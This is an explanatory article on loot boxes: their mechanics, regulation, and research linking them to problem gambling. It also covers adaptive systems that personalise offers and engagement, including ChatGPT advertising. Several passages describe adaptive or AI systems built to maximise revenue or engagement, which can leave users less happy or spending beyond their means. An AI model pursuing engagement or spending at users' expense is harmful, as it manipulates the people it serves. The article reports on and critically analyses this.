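# Loot Boxes, Their Regulation, and AI Systems That Optimise Spending and Engagement for Each User

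## What are loot boxes, and how do they differ from a system that adapts to each player?

A loot box is a video game reward with random contents that a player buys with real money, either directly or through a virtual currency. The player learns what is inside only after paying. Loot boxes spread during the 2010s as game companies came to rely on in-game sales. Since about 2018, researchers have studied whether loot boxes are linked to problem gambling, which is gambling that disrupts a person's life.

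An adaptive system is software that uses data about a person to choose what to offer, charge, show or tell them, and learns from their response. A game can combine such software with loot boxes, but either can exist without the other. For example, an online shop can use adaptive software without any element of chance.

### What players buy

Many loot boxes appear in free-to-play games. *Predicting Customer Lifetime Value in Free-to-Play Games* (2022) defines these as games that people can play without paying upfront, and possibly without ever paying, while the company sells virtual goods and extra features in the game. Advertising is the second main source of income. Free entry attracts a very large audience. ICPEN (2025), an international network of consumer protection agencies, estimates that 3.3 billion people played games in 2024.

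The simplest kind of sale is a direct purchase, in which the buyer picks a known item and gets it. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* describes how *Heroes of the Storm*, a free team-based game, used to sell decorative items for characters both directly and in "loot chests", which held a random selection. Players paid for both in the same virtual currency, coins, gems or points that they buy with real money and spend inside the game. After 24 March 2019, players could still earn the chests by completing objectives but could no longer buy them. The ESRB, which rates games in North America, makes the same distinction on its labels. According to *In-Game Purchases*, a page by the ESA, the US industry's trade association, a game that sells digital goods carries the label "In-Game Purchases", and the ESRB adds "Includes Random Items" if players cannot know before paying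 what they will receive.

Loot boxes do not have to look like boxes. *Loot Box State of Play 2023* (Xiao, 2023) also counts card packs that imitate collectible card games, prize wheels, and systems for summoning a random character, which players call gacha after a Japanese toy vending machine. Games also give loot boxes away, for instance as a reward for defeating an enemy, but regulation concerns the ones players pay for.

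Loot boxes differ in whether players can sell the contents, which matters a good deal in law. In *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a shooting game, players pay to unlock sealed weapon cases. Most of the contents are worth little, but *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* describes a weapon decoration that players could resell for over $4,000. In many other games, the item stays with the account that won it and has no cash value.

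Xiao reports that about 75% of the highest-grossing mobile games in Western markets sell loot boxes, as do about 90% of those in East Asian markets. In a 2022 survey by the UK's gambling regulator, 24% of 11–16-year-olds said they had bought a loot box.

### One purchase, from card payment to random item

One example is *Genshin Impact*, a free role-playing game released in September 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against its publisher, HoYoverse, puts the game's gross sales of digital content at more than $4 billion, mainly from virtual currency that players spend on loot boxes.

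The player first pays by card for Genesis Crystals. 160 crystals cost between $2.42 and $2.67, depending on how many the player buys at once (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The player then exchanges the crystals, one for one, for a second currency called Primogems. Players can also earn Primogems by playing, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, but they can get crystals only with real money. The player exchanges 160 Primogems for a token that opens one box, which the game calls a Wish. In a typical time-limited promotion, the box has a 0.3% chance of containing the featured hero and a 0.3% chance of containing another hero from the top, "5-star" class, but it nearly always contains something more ordinary.

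If every box has a fixed 0.3% chance of containing the hero, a player needs to open 333 boxes on average (1 divided by 0.003), at a cost of roughly $800 to $890. About 37% of players who open 333 boxes will still not have the hero. The odds in *Genshin Impact* are better than this because the game guarantees a 5-star item after a set number of failures in a row. According to the complaint, consumers still commonly have to buy dozens of boxes, for hundreds of dollars, to get a single 5-star prize.

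Officials disagreed about how confusing the chain of currencies is. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency that referred the case to the Department of Justice, wrote that the exchange steps are hard for anyone to follow and hardest for children. Ferguson, one of its commissioners, dissented, arguing that only two of the steps involve a rate other than one to one and that shoppers do the same sums when they compare jars of peanut butter. His argument seems fair for the price of one Wish, which takes a single division to work out. The price of the hero also depends on the odds, and Ferguson agreed that the company had misled its players on that point.

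### Variable-ratio reward

Psychologists compare loot boxes with slot machines because both pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, in which a prize arrives after an unpredictable number of tries. A café that gives away every tenth coffee uses a fixed ratio, so its customers always know how many more they have to buy. On a variable ratio, any try might win, and a long losing run looks much like an ordinary wait, so people have no clear signal to stop. *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* summarises the expected result: people pick up the behaviour readily, repeat it often, and continue even as the rewards become scarcer.

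Buyers may also misread the odds. *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms* describes "chasing", in which a player keeps buying because they mistakenly believe that a run of failures makes the next box more likely to contain a good item. When every box has the same odds, past purchases don't affect the next one. But with a guarantee like the one in *Genshin Impact*, a player close to the threshold has better prospects than one who has just begun, and so has a sound reason to buy a few more.

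In *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses*, Larche, Chini and colleagues (2019) tested the comparison with slot machines on students who played *Overwatch*, a shooting game. In an online survey, 47 students watched 49 recordings of boxes opening and rated their urge to open another from 0 to 100. The average was 25 after the most ordinary boxes, 33 after the middle tier and 44 after boxes with a "legendary" item. In a laboratory experiment with 40 valid participants, skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose more after legendary items than after other boxes, and players pressed the button to continue slightly harder. They also paused for longer, 5.7 seconds against 4.9 for the ordinary boxes, much as slot-machine players pause after a win. Arousal was already rising during the two seconds when the box shakes before it opens.

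The participants spent no money and were watching someone else's boxes, so the study measured excitement and stated urge rather than actual buying. Unlike slot machine winnings, the *Overwatch* items have value only inside the game. Players still responded strongly, which suggests that the prize need not be money for the schedule to affect people. Other evidence is needed to determine whether it leads to gambling problems.

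### From capsule toys to a $23 billion market

The first well-known government action came in Japan. Kasahara and Hounslow (2012), in *Japan*, trace gacha to machines that sell a random toy in a capsule for a few hundred yen. Mobile games copied the idea at about 200 to 300 yen a draw, and some added "complete gacha", a further rare prize for anyone who collected a full set of random items. Sets are expensive to finish because collecting ten equally likely items takes about 29 draws on average, including ten for the last item alone. Some users reportedly spent 100,000 yen a month or more, then about $1,250. In May 2012 Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency declared complete gacha an illegal prize under consumer law, relying on a 1977 notice against prizes for combinations of cards. Caoili (2012), in *Japanese government restricts controversial virtual goods practice*, reported that companies which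 continued would face penalties, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Japan formalises 'complete gacha' ban* gave 1 July as the starting date. Kasahara and Hounslow, both at a Tokyo law firm, wrote that the announcement did not itself have the force of law. Many platforms dropped complete gacha anyway, while ordinary gacha continued.

The turning point in the West was *Star Wars Battlefront II* in November 2017. Players objected that a $60 game also charged for random crates containing characters and features they wanted, and regulators in Belgium began to examine whether this was gambling. *‘Star Wars Battlefront II’ Developer Caves on In-Game Purchases Amid Gamer Outcry* (Huddleston, 2017) reported that the publisher, Electronic Arts, temporarily turned off all in-game purchases the night before the worldwide release.

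The business kept growing. Chance-based mechanics brought in $23 billion worldwide in 2025, according to S&P research that Bloomberg cited in The Star's *Video games in Europe face new restrictions on age, ‘loot boxes’*. The market researcher Newzoo put all game revenue that year at $196.7 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Global game revenues hit $196.7B in 2025, up 7.4%*. These figures suggest a share of roughly 12%, though the two firms may not count the same things.

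### When the software chooses the terms

Players get different items from loot boxes, but usually on the same terms. Everyone who opens a Wish in the same promotion, for example, faces the same base odds. A company may hide those odds. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) reports that *Counter-Strike* shows only the rarity category of the possible items, and that approximate odds are public for the Chinese market only because regulation there requires it. But there is still a single set of odds, which anyone can estimate by recording enough openings.

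An adaptive system has no single set of terms to publish. Two people who open the same shop at the same time may see different goods at different prices, and what each of them sees may change tomorrow depending on what they did today. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes a system that chose a daily discount of 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% for each of more than 20 million customers of a large online retailer. In a randomised test, which assigns users by chance to different versions of a product, the system raised revenue by 4.5%, partly by directing discounts to the customers who responded to them.

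A company can vary what it offers each user, at what price, when, and with what message. In games, the offer can include the gameplay itself. *Predicting Customer Lifetime Value in Free-to-Play Games* explains that a company can predict how much a player will be worth to it and use the prediction to aim special offers at groups of players, adjust how the game progresses, or put on custom events.

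The logic of adapting to each person is easiest to see in pricing. *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions* (2024) tested several learning programs that gave coupons to simulated shoppers. The programs gave 50% coupons mainly to price-sensitive shoppers and mostly gave the others nothing. The shoppers who got no coupons brought in nearly 50% more revenue on average, and giving a discount to someone who would have bought anyway loses money.

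Timing can matter as much as the size of the discount. Baek and colleagues also model a customer who remembers the best offer of the past several days and is more likely to buy when today's offer compares well with it. The most profitable policy in that model is to repeat a cycle of poor offers followed by one good one. If the customer remembers six days of offers, the good offer comes once a week. A game can also present the same bundle to one player as a last chance and to another as a reward for loyalty, and a chatbot can write new wording for each person.

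Most of these examples come from retail, and they show what the technique can do more than how many games use it. According to the complaint against HoYoverse, the company tracks each player's progress and purchases, and shares records of engagement, progress and spending with outside analytics and advertising firms. Software that set each player's terms would need such records, but keeping them is very different from letting software set those terms.

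How an adaptive system uses its data depends on its objective, the quantity its designers built it to increase. This might be revenue per user this week, revenue over a year, or days of use. The method in *Offer Personalization using Temporal Convolution Network and Optimization* (2020), for example, chooses items, times and discounts for each consumer to increase net revenue and customer retention. Changing the objective can change who gets which offer, even if the data and the algorithm stay the same. Whether a buyer could afford the purchase, or was glad of it a month later, counts only if the designers have found a way to measure it and include it in the objective.

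### Why time and attention become the target

Many adaptive systems are designed to increase engagement, which is use of a product measured in minutes, sessions, messages or return visits. For example, the analytics firm Apptopia estimated that the average time each daily user spent on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between 2 March and 11 May 2026. Digiday cited the estimate and read the fall as a poor sign for OpenAI's advertising plans.

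A company that sells nothing during a session may still want the session to be longer, because more use gives it more places to show advertisements and more chances of a click. A subscriber who comes back every day is also more likely to renew, and a player who is still around next month may yet buy something. Software also has far more to learn from engagement than from purchases, because purchases are rare while every user produces data on visits and time spent every day.

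Conversational AI has begun to earn money this way. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reported that advertisers could now pay for clicks, so OpenAI's revenue depends on what users do as well as what they see. This gives the company a reason to want engagement, but it does not prove that anyone has trained the chatbot to produce it. OpenAI denies that it optimises ChatGPT for time spent, according to Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?*, and promises in its own *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that answers will remain independent of advertising.

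Maximising engagement can harm users because people don't only spend time on what does them good. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which users have inconsistent preferences and the platform wants to serve them well but can observe only their behaviour. In the model, some changes to the content that raise engagement make users happier, while others make them less happy. A platform can steadily increase usage until people abruptly quit, and before they do, its usage figures can look equally good whether users are becoming happier or less happy.

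## Do loot boxes cause gambling problems or other harm?

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems. *To screen, or not to screen* (Xiao, Newall and James, 2023) counts more than a dozen surveys that found this link, and official reports in the UK, Spain and Australia have cited it. The reason for the link is much less clear. Loot boxes might lead players into gambling, but they might also appeal most to people who already have a gambling problem. Surveying people only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

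### What the surveys found

Most of the surveys measure gambling problems with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It has nine questions, such as how often a person has borrowed money or sold something to gamble. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", so the total runs from 0 to 27. Loot box researchers usually treat a score of 8 or more as problem gambling.

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, gave the PGSI to 7,422 adults recruited through gaming pages on Reddit and asked how much they spent per month on loot boxes and on other in-game items. Average loot box spending was around $5 among people with no gambling problems and around $30 among the 104 problem gamblers. The averages for other items were much closer, at around $5 and $10.

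The paper measures the strength of each link with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in spending that is associated with differences in gambling severity. It was 0.054 (about 5%) for loot boxes and 0.004 (about 0.4%) for other items. If people with gambling problems spent more on everything in games, the two figures should have been similar.

The recruitment message had told people that the survey was about loot boxes and gambling, which may have attracted players with experience of both. For *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, the same two researchers therefore used Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to advertise a survey about gamers' spending. They mixed the PGSI questions into a set about impulsiveness and removed anyone who guessed the topic. Among the remaining 1,172 Americans, η² for loot boxes was almost unchanged at 0.051.

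The contrast between loot boxes and other purchases was less clear this time. The η² for other purchases rose to 0.025, and only one of three statistical tests showed a difference in how the two kinds of spending related to gambling problems. In this sample, 207 people, or almost 18%, scored as problem gamblers, which is far above the rate in the general population.

The link looks stronger in teenagers. Zendle, Meyer and Over (*Adolescents and loot boxes*, 2019) surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18, again through Reddit, and found an η² of 0.120 for loot boxes and 0.032 for other purchases. Their gambling questionnaire was designed for adolescents, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those for adults.

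The same survey tested whether seven features of loot boxes made the link stronger. Only limited-time items and free boxes alongside the paid ones clearly did, and each added less than 1% to the variation the analysis could explain. Being able to sell the contents for money made no clear difference once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Only four of the teenagers who had bought boxes in the past month gave profit as a reason. The teenagers more often mentioned advantages in the game, particular items they wanted, or the fun of opening the box.

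Loot box spending has a small-to-moderate correlation with problem gambling. Xiao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) that found average correlations of 0.26 and 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.26, the two measures share about 7% of their variation. Zendle and Cairns point out that problem gambling has a similar correlation, about 0.25, with alcohol dependence.

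In the 2019 survey of American adults, a randomly chosen problem gambler would have spent more on loot boxes than a randomly chosen person without gambling problems about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. An effect of this size shows up reliably in large samples, but a player's loot box spending is a poor guide to whether that player has a gambling problem.

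A few surveys have found no link. Du and Wolfe (2026), in *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk*, surveyed 265 gacha game players under 18 and found no significant relationship between spending and gambling problems. But very few of the players had gambling problems, so the study had little chance of detecting a relationship. The low number of gamblers may also explain why a survey in mainland China, described by Xiao and colleagues, found no significant link. Only 9.9% of its participants said they gambled, compared with 40–60% in other countries.

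### Four explanations for the link

At least four explanations could account for these results. Loot boxes may lead people to gamble by getting them used to unpredictable rewards. People who already gamble may enjoy loot boxes because they resemble gambling. A trait such as impulsiveness may draw the same people to both. Or the questionnaires may inflate the link, because some players think of loot boxes when they answer questions about gambling.

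Sidloski and colleagues raised the concern in 2022 that problem gambling questionnaires may also pick up loot box spending. Xiao and colleagues explain that 68% of participants in one earlier sample and 86% in another agreed that loot boxes are a form of gambling, and that most surveys had no instruction to leave them out. A player who worried about spending too much on loot boxes could therefore report a "problem with gambling" without ever having placed a bet. The survey would then be measuring loot box spending twice, and the two measures would correlate for that reason. In one dataset, 9% of participants said they had not gambled in the past year but still reported at least one symptom of problem gambling.

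Xiao and colleagues tested this idea by randomly dividing 2,027 UK adults into two groups. One group answered the PGSI without any guidance, as in most earlier surveys. The other group first saw a list of activities that count as gambling and was told not to include loot boxes, and only those who had gambled in the past year then answered the PGSI. If confusion about the word "gambling" had produced the link, the link should have been weaker in the second group. The correlation was 0.23 without guidance and 0.26 among the gamblers who received it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

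The lack of guidance raised people's scores. About 42% of those without guidance scored above zero, compared with 36% of those with it. The share who scored as problem gamblers was almost identical, at 4.5% and 4.6%, so the increase was mainly in mild scores. Earlier surveys probably overcounted players with minor gambling problems, but this confusion does not seem to be the main source of the link between loot boxes and gambling problems.

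A shared trait is harder to rule out. Impulsiveness is an obvious candidate, and Zendle and colleagues measured it in their survey of teenagers. Its correlation was 0.20 with gambling problems but only 0.06 with loot box spending. If impulsiveness alone connected the two, the correlation between them should have been about 0.01 (0.20 multiplied by 0.06), but it was 0.35. The survey measured impulsiveness crudely, with five yes-or-no questions, but the measurement error would have to be very large to explain that difference.

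A survey of young adults also linked buying loot boxes to problem gambling. The odds of problem gambling were about 11 times higher among buyers than among other participants, according to the World Lottery Association's *Forms of Gambling*. The link remained strong after the researchers adjusted for demographics, impulsiveness and the number of ways each person gambled.

However, researchers can only adjust for traits they have measured. Some people may have a particular taste for games of chance or find it hard to control any kind of spending. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (Etchells, Morgan and Quintana, 2022) found some support for a general spending problem. People who bought loot boxes spent an average of £12.65 a month on other game purchases, compared with £7.71 among those who did not.

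### Following players over time

If loot boxes lead to gambling, non-gamblers who buy them should be more likely to start gambling than those who don't. Several research teams have tested this by surveying the same people twice.

*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) describes one such study, which Brooks and Clark published in 2023. The participants were 18- to 25-year-olds in the UK, North America and Australia. About 11% of those who did not gamble at the start were gambling six months later. Among them, people who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling, and they spent more on it. Direct purchases did not predict who would start. In a second 2023 study, González-Cabrera and colleagues followed Spanish adolescents for six months. Those who used loot boxes more at the start later gambled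 more online and had more symptoms of problem gambling.

Brooks and Clark also used the Risky Loot Box Index, a scale they had developed earlier. It asks people how far they agree with five statements, such as that they often feel compelled to open another box after opening one, or that they have put off work or chores to get more boxes. Higher scores predicted both starting to gamble and spending more on it. *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* also reported a correlation of 0.35 between the index and the PGSI. These links are weak evidence about cause because the index measures loss of control as well as use of loot boxes. Someone who easily loses control would probably score high on the index and later get into trouble with gambling, even if the boxes had no effect on them.

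Palmer and colleagues repeated the Brooks and Clark study with players aged 19 to 25 in British Columbia, Canada, recruited through Reddit and a university gaming group. They excluded about 60% of the 317 completed responses to the first survey, including many from respondents who failed attention checks or were probably bots. Of the remaining 126 participants, 83 did not gamble. Only 54 of those 83 answered again six months later, and seven of them had begun to gamble.

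Seven people are too few for a standard statistical analysis to be very informative. It estimated that the odds of starting to gamble rose by 31% with each doubling of loot box spending, but the result was not significant (p = 0.118). The researchers then ran a Bayesian analysis, which uses new data to revise a starting estimate, called a prior. They based the prior on Brooks and Clark's results. This analysis estimated that the odds rose by 27% per doubling, with a Bayes factor of about 7.5, which counts as moderate evidence for an effect.

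Combining the two studies this way is reasonable, but the second does not independently confirm the first. Most of the information about who starts to gamble came from Brooks and Clark, and the seven new gamblers in Canada were too few to overturn it.

The Canadian data give firmer support for a link between loot box spending and how much people later spent on gambling. The standard analysis found a significant relationship (p = 0.005). Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with roughly a third more spending on gambling six months later, after adjusting for direct purchases.

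Both results have other weaknesses. Participants who dropped out had spent a median of $100 on loot boxes in the previous year, compared with $50 among those who stayed, so the study lost many of the heavier spenders most relevant to its question. It also counted people as non-gamblers if they said they did not "currently" gamble. Of those 83 people, 35 had gambled before, so some of the seven may have been returning to gambling. The study did not measure whether anyone's gambling had become a problem.

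A larger project in Belgium followed younger players for a year. Grosemans and colleagues (2025), in *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements*, surveyed 2,289 people aged 10 to 17 in the winter of 2021–22 and 2,197 a year later, but the results come from only the 561 who took part both times. The team tested whether using gambling-like features in games in the first year predicted gambling in the second, after allowing for how much each person already gambled. They also tested the reverse. Teenagers who had used these features gambled more a year later, but those who had gambled did not go on to use the features more. Attitudes explained part of the effect, because teenagers who had used the features were more favourable to gambling and more inclined to try it.

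The Belgian team studied loot boxes together with other "gambling-like elements", including prize wheels, casino games played without real money, and videos of other people gambling or opening boxes. A teenager who had done any of these once in the past year counted as a user, and 75% of the sample qualified in the study's first year. The team also defined gambling broadly, and scratch cards were the most common form. The researchers accept that their measure may overstate the teenagers' involvement, and they describe the effects as apparently modest.

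Researchers have also disagreed about the direction of the effect. Drummond, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, read the Brooks and Clark study as showing effects in both directions, whereas the Belgian team found an effect in only one. The participants' ages may partly explain the difference, since young adults can gamble legally and many already do.

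In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025), Hibai González of the University of Barcelona said that a third factor could attract the same people to both gambling and video games with gambling-like elements. But González thought the study discussed in the article suggested that people play the games first and gamble later.

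The fact that loot box use comes before gambling is weaker evidence of causation than it may seem, because children can open loot boxes years before they can legally enter a casino. A child with a strong taste for games of chance will usually come across loot boxes first and gambling later. The follow-up studies would find the same sequence whether or not loot boxes had created that taste.

### An experiment, and a game that removed its loot boxes

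An experiment can avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets loot boxes. *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* reports an experiment in which 153 adults spent 20 minutes matching coloured sweets in a puzzle game. A third could buy random power-ups, a third could choose the same power-ups from a shop, and the rest had no rewards.

Afterwards, everyone played a game that measures willingness to take risks by having players inflate 30 balloons on a screen. Each pump earned tokens, but if a balloon burst, the player lost the tokens earned from it. The three groups took very similar risks. In the comparison between the loot box group and the group that had no rewards, the data were about nine times more likely if loot boxes had no effect than if they increased risk-taking. In the comparison with the group that chose from a shop, they were about eleven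 times more likely.

This is fairly good evidence that a few minutes with random rewards does not make people noticeably more reckless straight away. It is weaker evidence about the effects of buying real loot boxes for years. The players bought power-ups with coins they had earned in the game, so they had little to lose, and they used only about a third of what they bought. Only seven participants had more than a low risk of gambling problems. The researchers also assigned people to groups in the order they signed up, instead of at random. Loot boxes could still lead to gambling in other ways, such as by making it seem normal, without changing how people behave in the balloon task.

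When *Heroes of the Storm* stopped selling loot chests, it became possible to test the effect on real purchases. For *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, Zendle surveyed players before and after the change. According to Drummond and colleagues, spending fell specifically among the players at greatest risk of gambling harm. This suggests that loot boxes had led these players to spend more, because players who were simply careless with money might have been expected to spend as much as before on items they could buy directly.

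The study covered one game and had no comparison group, so it cannot settle the matter. Other changes at the same time could have affected what people spent. The results support the idea that loot boxes attract people with gambling problems, but because the study measured spending inside the game, it cannot show whether removing the boxes made anyone gamble less.

### Distress and spending beyond one's means

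Loot boxes could also harm people who never gamble. Etchells and colleagues looked for signs of this among 2,728 adults from 51 countries who had recently played a game with loot boxes. They used separate questionnaires to measure mental wellbeing and psychological distress, which includes symptoms of anxiety and depression. Loot box spending had a correlation of 0.20 with gambling problems, but only 0.01 with wellbeing and 0.007 with distress. Their analysis gave moderate evidence that spending was unrelated to either wellbeing or distress.

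But most of these people spent very little. The average was about £8 a month, and 1,641 of them had spent nothing on loot boxes in the past month. Even the problem gamblers averaged only £23. A small group of players with serious problems could easily go unnoticed in such a sample.

Drummond and colleagues reanalysed the same data because £50 matters more to a poor player than to a rich one. They divided each person's loot box spending by their disposable income, the money left after tax and necessary expenses. About 27% of the people who bought no loot boxes had scores indicating extreme distress. They estimated that the risk of such a score was about twice as high for someone who spent all their disposable income on loot boxes as for someone who spent none.

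Very few people spend close to that much. About 1.4% of the sample had spent at least half of their disposable income on loot boxes, and 0.3%, or around eight people, had spent all of it or more. For a player who spends 5%, the same model implies a risk of about 28% instead of 27%. The extreme cases do not account for the whole result, though, because the researchers still found strong evidence of a relationship when they left out everyone who had spent half or more and used the full range of distress scores.

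The reanalysis's result may have other explanations. When the researchers added problem gambling to the model, the increase in risk fell from 102% to 67% and was no longer statistically significant, so some or all of the distress may be linked to gambling problems. Poverty may also play a part. Someone with only £20 to spare spends 50% of it on a single £10 purchase, and being short of money is distressing in itself. The analysis adjusted for disposable income, but a simple adjustment may not fully account for the hardship of people with the least money.

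Drummond and colleagues also applied their method to the survey from mainland China and found no relationship with distress. That survey used a shorter questionnaire, which also failed to detect several of the usual predictors of distress. Earlier work by the same team had found a relationship in samples from New Zealand, Australia and the United States. The results are too mixed to say that loot boxes generally make people unhappy.

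The evidence of financial harm is more direct, though it concerns few people. Spending more on loot boxes than one can afford is a harm, whatever one scores on a distress questionnaire. The share who reported spending all of their disposable income or more was 0.3% in the international survey and 3.4% in the Chinese one. These figures come from people's own rough estimates, and nobody checked them against bank or company records. According to TheGamer, researchers at Newcastle and Loughborough universities also concluded that loot boxes and similar features cause some children financial and emotional harm.

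### How loot boxes compare with casino games and sports betting

Recent studies have compared loot boxes with ordinary gambling products. Petrova (2026), in *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling*, reports on a study of adults who already gamble. Among them, buying loot boxes was associated with risks comparable to those of casino table games and greater than those of sports betting. Wagner, in the trade magazine GamesMarket, covered a study by researchers at five universities who described loot boxes as the gambling-like product most strongly linked to problem gambling.

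*Gambling and screening for gambling problems in high school students* found that, among the teenagers surveyed, gambling within video games, a broader category than loot boxes, was still associated with signs of problem gambling after accounting for other forms of gambling. The same was true of online casino games and sports betting.

These comparisons make loot boxes hard to dismiss as trivial, but they do not show which products cause the most harm. A popular form of betting has a weaker average link with problem gambling because it attracts many casual customers. A product that appeals mainly to people who will bet on almost anything can have a very strong link even if it does them little additional harm. Many adult gamblers who buy loot boxes may well be people of this kind.

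### What the evidence establishes about cause

The best-supported explanation is that people who gamble, especially those with gambling problems, are drawn to loot boxes. In the Canadian study, the median gambler had spent $240 on loot boxes in the past year, compared with $15 for the median non-gambler. Results from *Heroes of the Storm* suggest that the boxes themselves also lead people with gambling problems to spend more, but this evidence comes from a single game.

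Loot boxes may also turn some players into gamblers. Follow-up studies from several countries and age groups are consistent with this, but their samples were small or shrank over time. None of them can rule out that the same trait leads people first to loot boxes and later to gambling. The only experiment tested a different and much milder kind of exposure. There is even less evidence that loot boxes cause problem gambling, as opposed to an occasional bet or scratch card, because only one of these studies, by González-Cabrera and colleagues, tracked its symptoms.

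Even if the whole association were causal, the effect would probably be modest for most players. About 12% of the young adults in the two related studies started to gamble within six months. A 27% increase in the odds, which Palmer and colleagues estimated for a doubling of loot box spending, would raise that figure to about 15%. An increase from a few dollars to hundreds is several doublings, so the implied risk is considerably larger for the heaviest buyers.

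Researchers disagree about how much of this needs to be settled before governments act. Zendle and Cairns argue that regulation may be justified whether loot boxes create gambling problems or let companies profit from people who already have them. Etchells and colleagues are more cautious. They found no sign of worse mental health among buyers, and they warn that spending limits could make the items more desirable. Their null result is a good reason to doubt that loot boxes harm the average player, but it does not rule out that companies profit from people with gambling problems, who spent more on loot boxes in this survey too.

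## Is the harm confined to loot boxes, or do other spending and engagement features share it?

Games sell many things besides loot boxes, and some apps that people struggle to stop using sell them nothing. Direct purchases should be fairly safe if loot boxes do harm because their contents are random. But if the harm comes from the ways games get people to keep paying, removing the randomness would leave much of it in place.

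### Who supplies the money

Games with in-game purchases depend on a small group of heavy spenders, whom the industry calls "whales". For *Heavy spenders in digital games*, Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19 about everything they bought in games, random or not. In the past year, 818 of them had paid for something, spending €170 on average. The top 10% of these payers accounted for 61.4% of the spending. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone spends the same and 1 if one person does all the spending, was 0.854. The researchers cite a coefficient of 0.879 for gambling in Germany.

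The 85 heavy spenders had each paid at least €400 and averaged €1,005, or about €84 a month. The median payer had €50 a month to spend on everything. About 14% of the heavy spenders scored above the cut-off for gaming disorder, compared with 4% of the other payers. People with gaming disorder lose control over their gaming and put it before other parts of life. Among payers who also gambled, the heavy spenders had more symptoms of gambling disorder.

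Heavy spenders' families were about as well off as those of other payers. On a 13-point scale based on things like cars, housing and holidays, heavy spenders averaged 9.58 and other payers 9.71, a difference that was not significant. The scale measures the family's affluence, not the teenager's own money, but it gives no sign that heavy spending is concentrated among the well-off, and the same €1,000 is a greater loss to a poorer household.

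The pupils reported their spending from memory, and a few answers account for much of the total. The highest, €12,000, makes up almost 9% of all the spending in the study, although the heavy spenders' share would still be about 58% without it. The gambling results are weaker, because only the 103 payers who had gambled in the past year completed that questionnaire, and just 24 of them were heavy spenders. Nobody had validated the questionnaire's German translation. Like the other one-off surveys, this one cannot separate cause from effect.

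Pupils with gaming disorder accounted for 10.3% of the spending and those with probable gambling disorder for 14.7%, both well above their shares of payers. But at least 75% of the money came from pupils with neither disorder.

Amano and Simonov (2024), in *What Makes Players Pay?*, used the complete records of 2.5 million players of a free mobile puzzle game rather than relying on players' memories. 1.5% of players supplied 90% of the revenue, and 96% of in-game revenue came from loot boxes. The boxes contained characters that help players pass increasingly difficult stages, so the researchers could ask whether people bought them for that help or for the experience of opening them.

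Their method relied on the randomness of the boxes, which leaves similar players with different characters. A player who opens boxes for help in the game should open more when a new character would most improve the odds of winning, and should play more after getting a good one. Ordinary players played much more after receiving a rare character, but heavy spenders who already had a fairly strong collection hardly changed how much they played. In the researchers' model of players' choices, help in the game accounted for almost 90% of the value that ordinary players got from loot boxes, while opening the boxes itself accounted for 97% of the value for heavy spenders.

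The 97% includes everything the model could not attribute to help in the game, so a devoted collector of rare characters would look much the same as someone hooked on the thrill of opening boxes. The study also grouped players by how much they spent, so it does not show whether the heavy spenders were rich or had gambling problems. *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms* cites findings that people at the greatest risk of gambling harm spend the most on loot boxes, regardless of income.

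Heavy spenders are therefore more likely than other players to be at risk, and wealth does little to explain who spends heavily. Many heavy spenders are neither rich nor ill. In Austria, 73 of the 85 heavy spenders did not meet the cut-off for gaming disorder. They are not all young either. Scimex's *Video game money-grabbing tactics put vulnerable gamers at risk* reports a study in which 4 to 9% of adults over 66 said they overspent on in-game purchases.

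### Paying to win and paying to skip

A pay-to-win item gives its buyer an advantage, such as a stronger weapon or a higher level, and need not involve chance. *Pay-to-Win Gaming and its Interrelation with Gambling* (Steinmetz, Fiedler and colleagues, 2021) argues that these items turn competitiveness into spending, because players can pay to beat others, with no limit on how often or how much. Competitiveness is also a risk factor for problem gambling.

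The team screened 46,136 adult internet users in Germany, of whom about 13% had gambled online or played pay-to-win games. Among the 1,508 who had paid to get ahead in a game, 46.4% also gambled online. No more than about 13% of the whole group did, so pay-to-win buyers were at least three and a half times as likely to do so as the average respondent. They were 43 on average, and just over half were women.

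This survey cannot separate pay-to-win from loot boxes, because a loot box with contents that are useful in the game counts as both. Meschik and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found the two features had similar associations with both problem gambling and problem gaming.

Other games charge players to remove an annoyance. An energy timer makes players wait or pay to keep playing. "Pay or grind" makes them choose between paying and playing for an unrealistically long time. *The relationship between psycho-environmental characteristics and wellbeing in non-spending players of certain mobile games* cites an analysis of reviews in which players saw 52% of top-grossing mobile games as designed to drive spending. That figure measures how players feel about the games, and players may resent a feature that does them little harm.

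### Deadlines, daily rewards and virtual currencies

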